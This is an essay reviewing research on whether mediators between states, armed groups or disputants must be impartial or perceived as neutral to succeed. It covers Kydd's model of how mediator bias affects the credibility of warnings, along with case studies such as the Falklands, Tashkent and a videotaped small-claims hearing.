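# Do mediators need to be seen as neutral? Impartiality and success in negotiations among states, armed groups and other parties

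## What mediators do and what it means to call one neutral

In mediation, an outsider helps the parties to a dispute reach an agreement, which each of them remains free to refuse. Governments, rebel armies, employers and trade unions all use it. Scholars of international conflict have disagreed for half a century about whether the outsider has to be neutral. Oran Young argued in *The Intermediaries* (1967) that a third party's ability to play a meaningful role depends on its "being perceived as an impartial participant", by which he meant one with nothing to gain from aiding either side. Saadia Touval argued in "Biased Intermediaries" (1975) that a mediator doesn't need to be impartial to win the parties' acceptance or to do the job well. Andrew Kydd's *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) quotes both passages and treats the dispute as unresolved.

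Young's position was the common one at the time. Zartman (2008), in *Bias, Prenegotiation and Leverage in Mediation*, traces it to the study of labour disputes, where analysts had long considered impartiality essential, and to the everyday idea that a mediator stands between the parties. Many practitioners agreed. Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state who tried to mediate between Britain and Argentina over the Falkland Islands in 1982, wrote that "the honest broker must, above all, be neutral", though he admitted that he sympathised with the British. Touval's doubts came from the Middle East, where President Sadat of Egypt had just staked his country's fortunes on mediation by Henry Kissinger, whose government was close to Israel. In *The Peace Brokers*, Touval later examined three decades of Arab-Israeli mediation and again concluded that successful mediators do not have to be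 impartial.

Zartman and Touval (1985), in *International Mediation*, drew on eight case studies and argued that parties accept a mediator because they expect a better outcome with one than without. A mediator's closeness to the adversary can even help, since a friend of the adversary may be able to persuade it to agree. In the conflict over white minority rule in Rhodesia in the 1970s, both sides complained that the British and American mediators favoured their opponents, but accepted the mediation because neither thought it could win the war. The United States accepted Algeria as a go-between in the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979–81 because Algerian diplomats could reach people close to Ayatollah Khomeini. But Zartman and Touval also argued that a mediator cannot take up one side's cause and ignore the other's interests, and that the parties must believe it wants an outcome both can accept.

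Cases like Rhodesia show that mediators do not always need to be seen as impartial. They are much weaker evidence of how often partiality does harm, because Zartman and Touval worked mainly from histories of successful mediation, which would rarely mention a would-be mediator whom the parties had rejected as too partial.

Part of the disagreement is about how to define mediation. Svensson (2013), in *Research on Bias in Mediation*, points out that Young's definition already includes an impartial stance. That definition rules out biased mediators, so nobody using it can ask whether bias helps or hurts. Svensson prefers to leave impartiality out of the definition and study its effect empirically, which seems right.

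### Mediation, arbitration and the work of a mediator

Carnevale and Choi, in *Culture in the Mediation of International Disputes* (2000), describe mediation as negotiation continued with a third party's help, since the disputants keep the right to reject anything the mediator suggests. In arbitration, by contrast, the parties agree in advance to accept the arbitrator's verdict.

A party can reject what a biased mediator proposes, whereas a biased arbitrator can make it lose its case outright, so the reasons for wanting a neutral judge do not apply to mediators without further argument. They still have some force, because refusing can also harm a party. Zartman and Touval note that a party that rejects a powerful mediator may damage its relations with that mediator or prolong a war it would like to end.

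Zartman and Touval divide mediators' work into three roles. As a communicator, the mediator carries messages between parties who dare not meet, including concessions that would look like weakness if one side offered them directly. As a formulator, it proposes solutions that the parties have not thought of or cannot risk suggesting. Carnevale and Choi give the example of Ralph Bunche, the United Nations mediator in the 1949 Arab-Israeli armistice talks. Israel wanted Syrian troops back behind an earlier border, and Syria wanted to keep the ground it had taken. Bunche proposed that the troops withdraw and the areas along the border be demilitarized. As a manipulator, the mediator uses its own resources to move the parties, which requires leverage, the ability to reward, punish or protect them.

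Communicating and formulating come close to what Zartman and Touval call "pure" mediation, in which the mediator's only preference is for a solution that satisfies the parties. Manipulation turns a two-sided bargain into a three-sided one. Some scholars distinguish two kinds of mediator. Kydd cites Thomas Princen, who separated "neutral" mediators, who are weak and impartial, from "principal" mediators, who have power and interests of their own. Smith (1994), in *Mediator Impartiality*, argued that impartiality is crucial under certain conditions and that comparative studies go wrong when they lump different styles of mediation together. Young and Touval could then both be right, each about a different kind of mediator. But a single mediator may carry messages one week and offer aid the next, so this division is coarse, and it is more informative to consider each task separately.

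### How two sides can miss a deal that both prefer

Mediators are useful mainly because parties sometimes fail to find agreements that would suit them. A simple hypothetical negotiation shows two ways this can happen.

Governments A and B both claim an oilfield worth 100. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning all of it, so fighting brings each side 50 on average, before costs. War would cost A 20, which leaves it with 30. This is A's reservation value, the worst deal it would accept. War would cost B either 10 or 40, and only B knows which. B's reservation value is 40 at the lower cost and 10 at the higher one. A party's resolve is its willingness to fight or walk away rather than concede, so B's resolve is high if war would cost it 10 and low if war would cost it 40.

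Whether B's resolve is high or low, some deals are better than war for both governments, such as a split of 55 for A and 45 for B. Now suppose that A can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, that B accepts anything that at least matches its reservation value, and that A sees a one-in-four chance that B has high resolve. If A offers 40, B accepts whatever its resolve, and A keeps 60. If A offers 10, B accepts if it has low resolve, which leaves A with 90, but fights if it has high resolve, which leaves A with 30. Offering 10 gives A an average of ¾ × 90 + ¼ × 30 = 75, which is more than 60. So it makes sense for A to offer 10, even though one time in four the result is a war that leaves both governments worse off than the 55–45 split would have.

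B cannot prevent this by announcing that it has high resolve. If A believed the announcement, B would receive 40 instead of 10, so B would make it even with low resolve, and A has no reason to believe it. Economists call such statements cheap talk. A speaker can make them as easily when they are false as when they are true, so listeners believe them only if the speaker has a reason to be truthful. Kydd, who builds on James Fearon's 1995 account of why bargaining breaks down, adds that B has just as much reason to bluff to a mediator as to A. A mediator can help only if it has learned something about B's resolve from other sources, such as its own intelligence services, and A has reason to believe its report.

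Negotiations can fail in a second way, even when neither side has secrets. Suppose A knows that B has high resolve, and the two consider an even split. Each would get 50, which is more than the 30 that A expects from war or the 40 that B expects. But to carry out the split, B must first withdraw its troops from the hills above the oilfield, which would raise A's chance of winning a war to 90 percent. War would then be worth 70 to A (90 less its costs of 20), so A would have no reason to settle for less, and B could hope for 30 at most. B does better to fight now for 40. The two sides face a commitment problem, because even if A sincerely promises to respect the even split, it cannot assure B that it will still want to keep the promise later.

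Svensson argues that the problem in civil wars often lies with the rebels, because the government fears they will exploit the recognition and power that a settlement gives them. Better information about resolve does not help a party in this position. It needs some assurance about how the other side will behave later, and a mediator who can provide that may be quite different from one who can report credibly on resolve. Kydd has modelled the two tasks separately, with one mediator who warns one side that the other will fight and another who vouches that each side will keep its word.

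### Four meanings of "neutral"

Suppose a mediator now enters the dispute over the oilfield. People who call it neutral may have four different things in mind.

People who call a mediator neutral or unbiased may mean, as Kydd does, that it has no preference between any two settlements over which the parties disagree. Such a mediator is as content with a 60–40 split as with a 40–60 one, while a biased mediator prefers the settlements that one side prefers. A neutral mediator may still want an agreement very much, and Kydd assumes that every mediator is worse off when talks collapse.

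"Neutral" is also used more loosely for a mediator with a moderate preference, who cares about the outcome but wants one that falls between the two sides' demands, such as an even split. Such a mediator will oppose either side when it demands 70 percent, so each side may at times see the mediator as an enemy.

For other people, neutrality means being equally close to both sides in politics, trade, culture or past support. For still others, it means treating both sides even-handedly during the talks. Carnevale and Choi distinguish bias of source, which lies in the expectations that a mediator's ties create, from bias of content, which lies in what the mediator does, such as making a proposal that favours one side. Conduct is hard to judge from a single episode. *A Formal Framework for Mediator Mechanisms and Motivations* (1992) describes a "responsive" form of impartiality, in which a mediator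 becomes more eager to help one disputant the better the other is already doing. Someone who watched such a mediator for one afternoon might see it help only one side and wrongly call it biased.

A mediator can be neutral in some of these four senses but not in others. Suppose a neighbouring kingdom mediates over the oilfield. It wants an even split, because a pipeline through its territory will earn most if both governments pump oil, so it is moderate but has a preference. It shares a language and a defence pact with A, so its ties are unequal. Its envoy gives the delegations equal time, relays messages word for word and shows each draft to both at the same moment, so its conduct is impartial. If the kingdom cancelled the pact, its ties would become more equal but its preference would not change. If it bought shares in A's oil company, it would begin to prefer A's terms, but the envoy might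 behave exactly as before. Conversely, a mediator that cares only about getting a signature has no preference among settlements, and may therefore press hardest on whichever party gives way more easily.

Perceived neutrality, a fifth matter, is the parties' own belief that the mediator favours none of them. None of the above determines what A and B believe. B's ministers may conclude from the defence pact that the kingdom is A's agent, while A's ministers, who expected an ally to take their side, feel betrayed.

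The Soviet mediation between India and Pakistan at Tashkent in 1966 shows how the same mediator can be described as both neutral and partial. The Soviet Union had closer ties to India. Carnevale and Choi stress the even-handed conduct of its premier, Aleksei Kosygin, who took care over balanced press coverage and even alternated which country he named first. Zartman and Touval focus instead on Moscow's aims of keeping India's friendship and drawing Pakistan away from China, which they describe as two partialities that offset each other. A mediator with unequal ties, interests on both sides and fair conduct is neutral in some senses and not in others, so the claim that "neutral mediators do better" is incomplete without specifying which kind of neutrality helps.

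### What counts as success

Judging whether one mediator is better than another also requires a measure of success. Four are common: whether talks begin, whether the parties sign an agreement, whether its terms are good, and whether the peace lasts.

Statistical studies often measure success by whether the parties sign an agreement. Bercovitch and Lee used a list of 1,583 mediation attempts in international conflicts between 1945 and 1995. They counted an attempt as successful if it led to a ceasefire, a partial settlement or a full settlement. This measure is easy to apply, but it counts a truce that holds for a week the same as a treaty that ends the conflict. They also left out attempts that the parties rejected, so the measure doesn't cover the mediator's first task, which is to get the parties to accept mediation at all.

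A mediator can succeed at one stage and fail at another because each stage requires something different. Talks begin when both parties think the mediator may be useful to them. They sign only if the terms are better for each of them than no deal, and a deadline or a bribe can sometimes get them to sign. Peace lasts only if they still prefer the deal after circumstances change, which is the commitment problem again. In Namibia, five Western governments won agreement in 1978 to a plan for elections, but the agreement fell apart almost at once. Over the Falklands, by Zartman's account, Switzerland was unbiased and made no progress, while the United States, which everyone knew favoured Britain, later helped to bring Britain and a newly democratic Argentina to the table. The two countries restored diplomatic relations but did not settle who owns the islands, so whether that mediation succeeded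 depends on how success is measured.

Svensson similarly compares two Scandinavian efforts in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Norway's secret Oslo channel brought the parties themselves together and led to the creation of the Palestinian Authority. Sweden had earlier mediated between the Palestine Liberation Organization and the United States, Israel's main supporter, and helped turn the United States from a backer of one side into a peace broker. Svensson reports that many now regard the Swedish effort as the more lasting achievement, a judgment about long-term influence that counting signed agreements would not measure.

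Even good terms can involve trade-offs. An amnesty makes it easier for leaders to sign, since they need not fear prison afterwards, but it also lets people who committed abuses go free. Svensson finds that mediators who lean toward a government tend to broker agreements with amnesties that protect the government's side.

### The United Nations' position

The United Nations sets out the official case for impartiality in its *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012), which the Secretary-General issued at the General Assembly's request. The *Guidance* calls impartiality "a cornerstone of mediation" and warns that a process perceived as biased can undermine progress. It advises mediators to treat all actors fairly, refuse outside support with conditions that affect their impartiality, keep their distance from punitive measures against a party, and hand over to someone else if they can no longer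 stay balanced.

The same text holds that impartiality is "not synonymous with neutrality". A United Nations mediator has a mandate to uphold certain principles and may have to tell the parties so. For example, the mediator cannot endorse an agreement that grants amnesty for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes or gross violations of human rights. By Kydd's definition such a mediator may well be biased, because it prefers some settlements to others, and the party with more crimes to answer for will usually want the settlements the mediator rules out. The United Nations had already drawn this distinction in 1999, when it stated that impartiality must not mean neutrality in the face of evil (quoted in Nakatsuka, *Henry Kissinger's Mediation in the First Disengagement Agreement between Israel and Egypt*).

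The United Nations mainly asks mediators to act impartially and to be seen to do so. It advises that closeness to the parties neither disqualifies a mediator nor is automatically an advantage. Its one demand about preferences is that a mediator should have no material interest in the outcome. Kosygin at Tashkent would have met the standard of conduct but failed that demand, as would most governments that mediate for strategic reasons. The advice is based on consultation with states, mediators and civil society groups, and does not compare mediators who met the standard with those who did not.

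Acting fairly also does not guarantee that a mediator will look fair. Svensson describes this problem in civil wars, where a recognized government faces a weaker rebel group. Treating the two sides exactly alike leaves the rebels at a disadvantage, but helping them catch up looks like taking their side. In Sri Lanka, Norway supported the Tamil Tigers' capacity to take part in the peace process and came to look partial to them.

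## What makes parties see a mediator as impartial

A mediator cannot decide how the parties will see it. The parties infer whether the mediator favours the other side from what they can observe, such as who pays it or how it runs a meeting, though each of the usual signs can mislead them.

### What the parties observe and infer

Parties can judge impartiality most directly by whether the mediator gains more from one outcome than another. *The strategic use of caucus to facilitate parties' trust in mediators* (Poitras, 2013), a study of workplace disputes, cites work finding that people trust others more readily when they think the others have nothing to gain from abusing that trust. Mediators should therefore show that their reward does not depend on how the dispute ends. But parties can only judge the stakes they know about. In the oilfield dispute, B might accept a distant republic that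 buys no oil from either government, without knowing that the republic's finance minister owns shares in A's oil company. A mediator with no interest in the terms may also badly want a signature, and a party under pressure to sign may mistake the mediator's haste for hostility. In *Building Trust in Peace Mediation* (Gehrig, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023), a review based on published research and interviews, one practitioner says that some mediators act like strikers in a football match who want to score quickly for their own prestige, when they should act like referees.

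Weakness can reassure the parties too. A mediator without an army or an aid budget cannot punish anyone for refusing, so letting it in seems safe. But it may still favour one side, for instance by wording a draft to suit that side, or depend on a stronger state that has preferences of its own. Power does not always make parties trust a mediator less, either. Gehrig and colleagues list stature, and the perception that a mediator has leverage and resources, among the things that help to build trust. They locate the danger in how mediators use power. A practitioner warned them of a "trust backlash" when parties feel that someone is manipulating the process, for instance with hard deadlines.

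Parties also look at a mediator's ties, and may infer from equal ties that it has no reason to prefer either side. But different kinds of ties can't be measured on the same scale. If the republic sells grain to A and trains B's police, A may object to the training and B to the grain, and each may think the other is closer to the republic. Known ties also affect how people interpret a third party's actions. Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2017), in *The Politics behind Perceptions of Political Bias*, cite experiments in which readers judged identical news items to be more favourable to the left when they were attributed to a left-wing source, and more favourable to the right when they were attributed to a right-wing one.

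Equal treatment can matter even when the mediator treats both sides badly. In the experiments in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Hostile Mediators*, negotiators became more willing to reach an agreement when the mediator was hostile to both of them, because they then had a common enemy. The effect disappeared when the mediator was hostile to only one of them. However, the experiments measured willingness to agree, not whether the negotiators saw the mediator as impartial.

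Parties can also judge a mediator by their record of past mediation. Gehrig and colleagues note that people can trust someone's competence on reputation, without any firsthand knowledge, and that a person whom the parties already trust can vouch for a newcomer. Trust gained in these ways does not last long. A senior mediator told Gehrig and colleagues that connections can secure a first meeting with a party, but only empathy, respect and understanding will lead to a second. A record is also better evidence of skill than of even-handedness, because outsiders see the agreements and not what happened in the room. It may even count against the mediator, because many senior mediators have had careers in government, and current and former officials can find it harder to empathise with armed groups that fight governments.

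Some mediators rely on a role whose holders are supposed to be neutral, including professional mediators, clergy and religious bodies such as the Community of Sant'Egidio, a Catholic association. Parties may infer that such people would betray their vocation or lose their livelihood by taking sides. But the role also raises expectations. Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan argue that people understand bias as a departure from the neutrality they expect, and they find accusations of bias against journalists, academics, courts and police. The role may therefore help a mediator gain entry to a negotiation but also make each lapse look worse.

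Fair procedure is the sign of impartiality that mediators control most directly. The parties notice who speaks first, how long each side speaks, and how the mediator phrases questions. In the workplace disputes that Poitras studied, parties who saw the mediator as favoring neither side also tended to trust the mediator (a correlation of 0.80, where 1 would be perfect). Both ratings came from the same questionnaire, which probably inflates the figure. Procedure can still mislead the parties, because each sees only part of it and judges that part from its own side.

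### Why even treatment can look hostile

Pro-Israeli and pro-Arab viewers who watched the same American television coverage of the 1982 Beirut massacre each rated it as biased against their side. Psychologists call this the hostile media phenomenon. It happens partly because partisans disagree about what a fair account would be. As Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan point out, someone who believes their side is right on 90 percent of the disputed points will probably think a report is unfair if it splits those points evenly. They also cite polling on the Supreme Court ruling that secured the American presidency for George W. Bush in 2000, which 88 percent of his supporters thought fair and 78 percent of Al Gore's supporters thought unfair.

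Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan think that disagreement is only part of the explanation. In their account, partisans judge, mostly unconsciously, whether a message threatens their group. That judgment depends on whether the message seems to favour the other side, whether their own group is winning or losing, and how much effect the message is likely to have.

Their evidence comes from other researchers' experiments. Hartmann and Tanis told some people that their group had almost no public support and others that it had overwhelming support. All of them then read the same article. Those told that their group had little support found the article biased against them, while the others found it neutral. Gunther and his colleagues presented one text either as a published news story or as a student's essay. Partisans on both sides saw the news story as hostile but rated the essay as neutral or even favourable.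 A later experiment found that the size of the likely audience did not affect the judgments of people without a side, or of partisans when the text clearly favoured them.

The text was identical, so disagreement with its content alone cannot explain why the ratings changed. Gunther's group instead attributes the change to partisans classifying more of the content as hostile when they expect it to reach many people. Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan reply that the group measured this only after asking about bias, so people may have been justifying an answer they had already given. That objection is reasonable, but it does not show that threat explains the change.

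Partisans also object more to bias they acknowledge when it hurts their own side. *When do we care about political neutrality?* (Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2018) reports three studies, in Israel and the United States, with 886 participants in all. In one, 346 Israelis read a news article about Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, said whether it was biased, and then said whether they would demand a correction if they were the editor. Among left-wing and right-wing voters, 49.3 percent of those who thought the article harmed their side would have demanded one, compared with 20.6 percent of those who thought it helped their side and 6.1 percent of those who thought it neutral. The gap between the first two groups remained after the researchers controlled for how strong people thought the bias was. People decided for themselves which way the article leaned, so the groups might have differed in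 other respects. A later experiment assigned the direction of the slant at random, and partisans again took bias more seriously when it hurt them.

If negotiators behave like these readers, a complaint of bias is weak evidence that a mediator is biased, and the other side's silence is weak evidence that the mediator is fair. A party that has just lost a battle may see hostility in a proposal that it would have thought balanced a month earlier. A proposal may also alarm both sides more if it is published than if it is made in private. This is different from reactive devaluation, in which a party values an offer less because its adversary made it. These are extrapolations, since most of the evidence concerns news coverage and the participants were not bargaining over anything. Unlike readers, negotiators may also claim to see bias when they don't, in the hope of better treatment. Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan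 deliberately leave such tactical complaints out of their account.

### An accusation on videotape

Disputants who think a mediator is biased rarely tell the mediator so, and hardly ever during the session. *Disputing Neutrality* (Garcia, Vise and Whitaker, 2002) analyses a case in which one did. The case, a small-claims hearing in the American Midwest, was one of thirty mediation sessions the researchers had videotaped for another purpose. The plaintiff, Sheila, said that the defendant, Doreen, had borrowed a CD player and $250 and not returned them. Doreen denied it, and eventually accused the mediator of favouring Sheila. The mediator, an experienced professional, said that nobody had accused her of this before.

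The trouble seems to have begun when the mediator tried to help Sheila, who fidgeted, avoided eye contact and spoke in a monotone, while Doreen sat calmly and paid attention. Garcia and colleagues suggest that the mediator thought Sheila was less able to take part and tried to compensate, a common technique that mediators call empowerment. The mediator opened Sheila's turn by asking what had been going on. At Doreen's turn, she looked at Sheila and suggested that "we" give Doreen a chance to respond and to tell "us" what happened "as she sees it". This made Doreen's account sound like a defence, with the mediator and Sheila as its audience.

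The difference continued through the hearing. The mediator asked supportive questions to help Sheila along, but when she intervened in Doreen's account, she mostly challenged it. She remarked on the stress Sheila must be under but said nothing similar to Doreen. She had not explained at the start that each woman could have several turns, so when she went back to Sheila, Doreen concluded that Sheila was getting two chances to speak and she was getting only one.

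Doreen eventually asked why the mediator felt the dispute was "just oh so stressful for Sheila" and not for her. The mediator said she was sorry if she seemed to be playing favourites, and denied that she was. But she gave no reason for asking about Sheila's feelings, began arguing with Doreen, and ended the hearing. Garcia and colleagues think a private talk with Doreen, or a pause to discuss the complaint calmly, might have saved the hearing.

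They take no position on whether the mediator really was biased. Everything the mediator did is ordinary practice, and Doreen reacted to the difference between what she and Sheila received. One remedy they propose is to tell both parties about any extra help given to one, so that the other can object or ask for help too. But the mediator still faces the dilemma that Norway faced in Sri Lanka, since one party or the other may object whether or not the mediator corrects an imbalance.

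The order of speaking also creates an imbalance, which careful phrasing reduces but does not remove. In research on community mediation cited by Garcia and colleagues, Cobb and Rifkin found that the first party to tell its story presents itself as in the right and sets the moral terms of the hearing. The second party then spends its turn answering accusations. Garcia and colleagues suggest that each party make a short opening statement before either gives a full account.

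Doreen may also have made her accusation because a recording threatened her case. Sheila claimed that in a recorded telephone call, Doreen's boyfriend said the couple still had the CD player. The mediator at first told Sheila there was no need to play the recording, but later told her she was welcome to. Doreen objected and made her accusation at that point. On Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan's account, threats lead partisans to see bias. We can't tell from a single hearing whether the unequal treatment or the recording mattered more.

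### Private meetings with one side

A mediator can show sympathy to one party in a private meeting, called a caucus. This may win that party's trust, but the other party does not know what the mediator is saying and may suspect favoritism.

Poitras tested a way to get the benefit without the suspicion. Twenty-four mediators at Quebec's labour standards commission took a one-day course. It taught them to concentrate on even-handedness in an opening joint session, at the risk of seeming cold, and then to show in a short private meeting that they understood the party's concerns. Employers and employees filled in questionnaires after their mediations. Poitras compared 167 questionnaires from two periods before the course with 84 from the period after it.

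Agreements took about 129 minutes to reach after the course, compared with about 150 before. The share of disputes that ended in agreement did not rise (82 and 77 percent in the two earlier periods and 76 percent in the later one), and neither did average trust in the mediator. It is unclear whether the time saving is statistically significant, because the article gives its significance level as 0.005 in one place and 0.022 in another, and only the first meets the 0.01 standard Poitras had set for these comparisons. Poitras also acknowledges that private meetings might save time simply by cutting short unproductive arguments.

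Before the course, a party's rating of the mediator's impartiality predicted its trust about twice as strongly as its rating of the mediator's empathy. Afterwards, empathy was more than three times as strong a predictor as impartiality. One of Poitras's explanations is that parties pay less attention to impartiality when they no longer see the mediator being kind to their opponent.

A mediator's private meetings with one party may reduce the other party's trust. Poitras did not ask the parties what they thought of the mediator's private talks with their opponents. Average ratings of impartiality did not change significantly after the course, so any loss of trust was probably small in these disputes. It could be much larger in a war, where a government that learns of long private talks with rebels may fear that the mediator is passing on military information or helping them plan.

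Privacy can also conceal unequal treatment. Earlier research by Welton and colleagues, which Poitras cites, found that mediators usually gave more support in private to the side that had filed the complaint. The parties used private meetings to disparage each other and to exaggerate. Poitras suggests this may be why such meetings do not produce more agreements.

### A mediator who leans but tells the truth

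A party can think a mediator favours the other side without thinking the mediator is lying. *Consuming Information from Sources Perceived as Biased versus Untrustworthy* (Wallace, Wegener and Petty, 2020) distinguishes between seeing a source as biased, meaning that it has a skewed view, and seeing it as untrustworthy, meaning that it is dishonest. Either perception can make the source less persuasive.

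In one of Wallace's experiments, which Courthouse News described, 169 undergraduates read a fictitious story about aid workers during an Ebola outbreak in the Congo. The workers had to send scarce resources either to the village where the outbreak began or to a larger city nearby. One of them argued for the village. Students found his advice less credible if they had read that he once served there with the Peace Corps, an American volunteer programme. Wallace said readers saw all the aid workers as honest and competent, so the loss of credibility came from suspicion that the worker's past had affected his judgment.

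Wallace also told Courthouse News that people can still use what a biased but honest source tells them, at least to understand one side of an issue, whereas a dishonest source may never be of much use. Wallace and colleagues report that when a source changes its position, seeing it as biased rather than dishonest can affect how much the change surprises people and how persuasive they find the new message.

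This suggests how a party might treat a mediator that openly favours the other side. Suppose B's ministers know that the neighbouring kingdom favours A but have always found its envoy truthful. If the envoy calls a 60–40 split in A's favour fair, they will discount his opinion. If he reports that A's cabinet has rejected B's map, they can believe him. If he says that A is asking for too much, they have particular reason to listen, because he is criticising the side he favours. They could not rely on either of these last two statements from an envoy they had caught lying. A mediator that cannot hide an alliance may therefore gain more from a reputation for honesty than from trying to look neutral.

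The experiment with the aid workers does not fully support that conclusion, because the students had nothing at stake and no reason to suspect that the man would lie to help the village. A government that badly wants A to prevail has a motive to lie, so B cannot be sure that an envoy who was honest about small things will be honest about the most important ones.

### Coded bias and perceived bias

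Researchers who compare many wars seldom ask the parties what they thought of the mediator. They usually infer its bias from records of alliances, trade or aid. Menninga (2023), in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, combines the biases of several mediators in the same conflict into a single score for how well those biases balance each other. Such measures reflect the researcher's view of a mediator's position, which a government or rebel group may not have shared.

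This affects how to interpret the statistics. If mediators allied with one side broker as many agreements as mediators with no allies in the conflict, the parties may have known about the alliances and not cared, which would count against the need for perceived neutrality. Or the allied mediators may have behaved so fairly that both sides came to see them as impartial, which would count in favour of it. We can't tell which from records of alliances. Alliances also tend to last for years, so these records would miss a change as fast as Doreen's, whose opinion of her mediator changed within one hearing.

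Perceived impartiality is easier to study in smaller disputes, and Garcia and colleagues note that most earlier research on mediator bias used surveys or interviews. The Quebec questionnaires recorded both how impartial the parties thought the mediator was and whether the dispute ended in agreement, so the two can be compared directly. The correlation was only 0.12, which Poitras treats as no relationship. One possible reason is that parties need some minimum level of trust, but more trust beyond that level does not produce more agreements.

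Almost all of the Quebec mediators may have been above that level. Their average score for impartiality was 5.26 out of 6, so the sample contained few parties who thought the mediator was against them. Parties who thought so may also have been less willing to fill in a questionnaire that the mediator handed out, and the response rate was 44 percent. The result is therefore a poor basis for predicting what a rebel commander will do if he believes the mediator works for the government.

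## Warning one side that the other will fight

Mediators often warn a party that its opponent will fight unless the party makes a concession. Such a warning can prevent a war, but only if the party believes it. Kydd set out to explain when a party should believe the mediator, and began with one warning that failed and another that seems to have worked.

After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, Alexander Haig tried to persuade its military rulers to withdraw. In a final attempt, he sent an envoy, Dick Walters, to see President Galtieri alone and tell him in Spanish that if there was no settlement, Britain would fight and the United States would support it. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." Britain fought and retook the islands.

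In June 1999, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade to see Slobodan Milošević, the Serbian leader and president of Yugoslavia. NATO had been bombing Serbia for more than two months over its expulsion of Albanians from Kosovo. A Russian source later said that the Russians had told Milošević to take the threat of a ground attack seriously. Milošević accepted NATO's terms, which a 2002 draft of Kydd's article describes as only slightly better than those he had rejected before the bombing.

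Kydd thinks the mediators' motives explain the difference. Haig sympathised with Britain, and wrote that impartial mediation was the most practical way to express this. Since he wanted Argentina to withdraw, he had reason to say that Britain would fight whether or not he believed it, so Galtieri could learn little from his warning. Russia, by contrast, sympathised with Serbia and had no obvious reason to frighten it into giving way. According to the draft, NATO wanted a mediator who leaned toward Serbia because only one who did could convince Milošević.

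The two cases illustrate Kydd's argument, but they are a poor test of it. The Kosovo case is disputed. Kydd cites Andrew Stigler, who argued that Russia no longer shared Milošević's aims and that the threat of invasion was not important. If Stigler is right, Milošević gave in for other reasons. The cases also differ in ways unrelated to the mediator. NATO had already shown for weeks that it would use force, and Haig threatened American support for Britain as well as giving a warning.

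### Why a mediator who only wants peace is not credible

In Kydd's model, two players bargain over something they can divide, such as territory. Player 1, like Argentina after the invasion, would rather keep what it holds than fight. Player 2, like Britain, may or may not prefer war to leaving things as they are. Player 1 offers a division, and player 2 either accepts it or fights. Player 1 does not know how much a war would harm player 2.

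The values in Kydd's figures are easier to follow on a scale where the whole territory is worth 100. Player 1 holds 60 and player 2 holds 40. In a war, player 1 would have a 40 percent chance of winning everything and a cost of 30, so war is worth 10 to it. War is worth 60 to player 2, minus a cost that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 40. Player 2 has high resolve if its cost is below 20, because it then prefers war to the status quo. The probability of this is 50 percent.

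If player 1 concedes nothing, it faces a 50 percent risk of war and gets 35 on average. If it offers 60, player 2 accepts whatever its cost of fighting, and player 1 keeps 40. Player 1 does best by offering 55. Player 2 then fights only if its cost is below 5, so the risk of war is 12.5 percent and player 1 gets about 40.6 on average.

The game now includes a mediator, who receives a signal about whether player 2's cost is high or low and reports to player 1 before the offer. The signal is wrong 40 percent of the time. Player 1 knows what the mediator wants but not which signal it received, and the mediator can lie.

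If player 1 believes a report that the cost is high, it offers only 50. If it believes a report that the cost is low, which amounts to a warning that player 2 will fight, it offers about 58. The risk of war depends on both the signal and the report:

| Signal the mediator received | Risk of war if it reports a high cost | Risk of war if it reports a low cost |
|---|---|---|
| High cost | 20% | 3.3% |
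| Low cost | 30% | 5% |

Whichever signal it receives, a mediator who only wants to avoid war does better to say that player 2 will fight. Player 1 can work this out, so it ignores the warning and offers 55, as it would without a mediator.

Perceived neutrality does not help a mediator with this task. Even if both players are certain that it favours neither, its warnings will be worthless, because its desire for peace gives it a reason to exaggerate. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, point out that an unbiased mediator with no preference between war and peace could be credible. Kydd similarly observes that a stranger who is asked the time has nothing to gain from giving a wrong answer. But someone who does not care whether there is a war has little reason to mediate.

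### How much bias honesty requires

A mediator who wants player 1 to keep territory has some reason to admit that player 2 is probably bluffing. Kydd measures bias by how much the mediator values each unit of territory that player 1 keeps. A neutral mediator has a bias of 0, and one who values the territory as much as player 1 does has a bias of 1. Negative numbers mean a bias toward player 2. He assumes that a war would cost the mediator 30, the same as it would cost player 1.

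Suppose the signal shows a high cost. If the mediator reports this honestly instead of giving a false warning, player 1 gets about 6.4 more units of territory on average. But the risk of war rises by 16.7 percentage points, which lowers the mediator's expected utility by 5. Honesty is worthwhile only if the mediator's bias is at least 5 divided by 6.4, or about 0.78.

If the signal shows a low cost, the mediator could gain player 1 about 5.4 units by falsely reporting a high one. But the lie would raise the risk of war by 25 percentage points, an average loss to the mediator of 7.5. It will therefore lie only if its bias is above about 1.38. Kydd calls such a mediator "more royalist than the king" because it would want player 1 to hold out when player 1, with the same information, would rather concede.

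A mediator with a bias between about 0.78 and 1.38 can therefore be honest whichever signal it gets. The range includes player 1's own value of 1 because a mediator with the same preferences as player 1 would make the same offer in its place, and so wants player 1 to have accurate information.

So a mediator that shares player 1's territorial aims must also be willing to accept about as much risk of war for a given gain in territory as player 1 would. Both limits in Kydd's formulas are proportional to the mediator's losses from a war. If those losses were 10 instead of 30, the range would be about 0.26 to 0.46. An ally that wanted the territory as much as player 1 but had so little to lose from the fighting would call every threat a bluff, and player 1 would have no more reason to listen to it than to a neutral mediator.

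The better informed a mediator is, the less biased it has to be to report honestly. If the signal were wrong only 10 percent of the time, a bias of about 0.17 would be enough, because a mediator who reported a high cost would be much less likely to cause a war by mistake. A strictly neutral mediator would still prefer to give a false warning if there was any chance of error. But a well-informed mediator may need only a slight bias toward player 1 to be credible, while a poorly informed one has to be nearly as partisan as player 1 itself.

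### Honest reports and the risk of war

Kydd writes that mediation in his model reduces the likelihood of conflict, but his formulas support this only in some circumstances. In the worked example, an honest and credible mediator leaves the overall risk of war unchanged at 12.5 percent.

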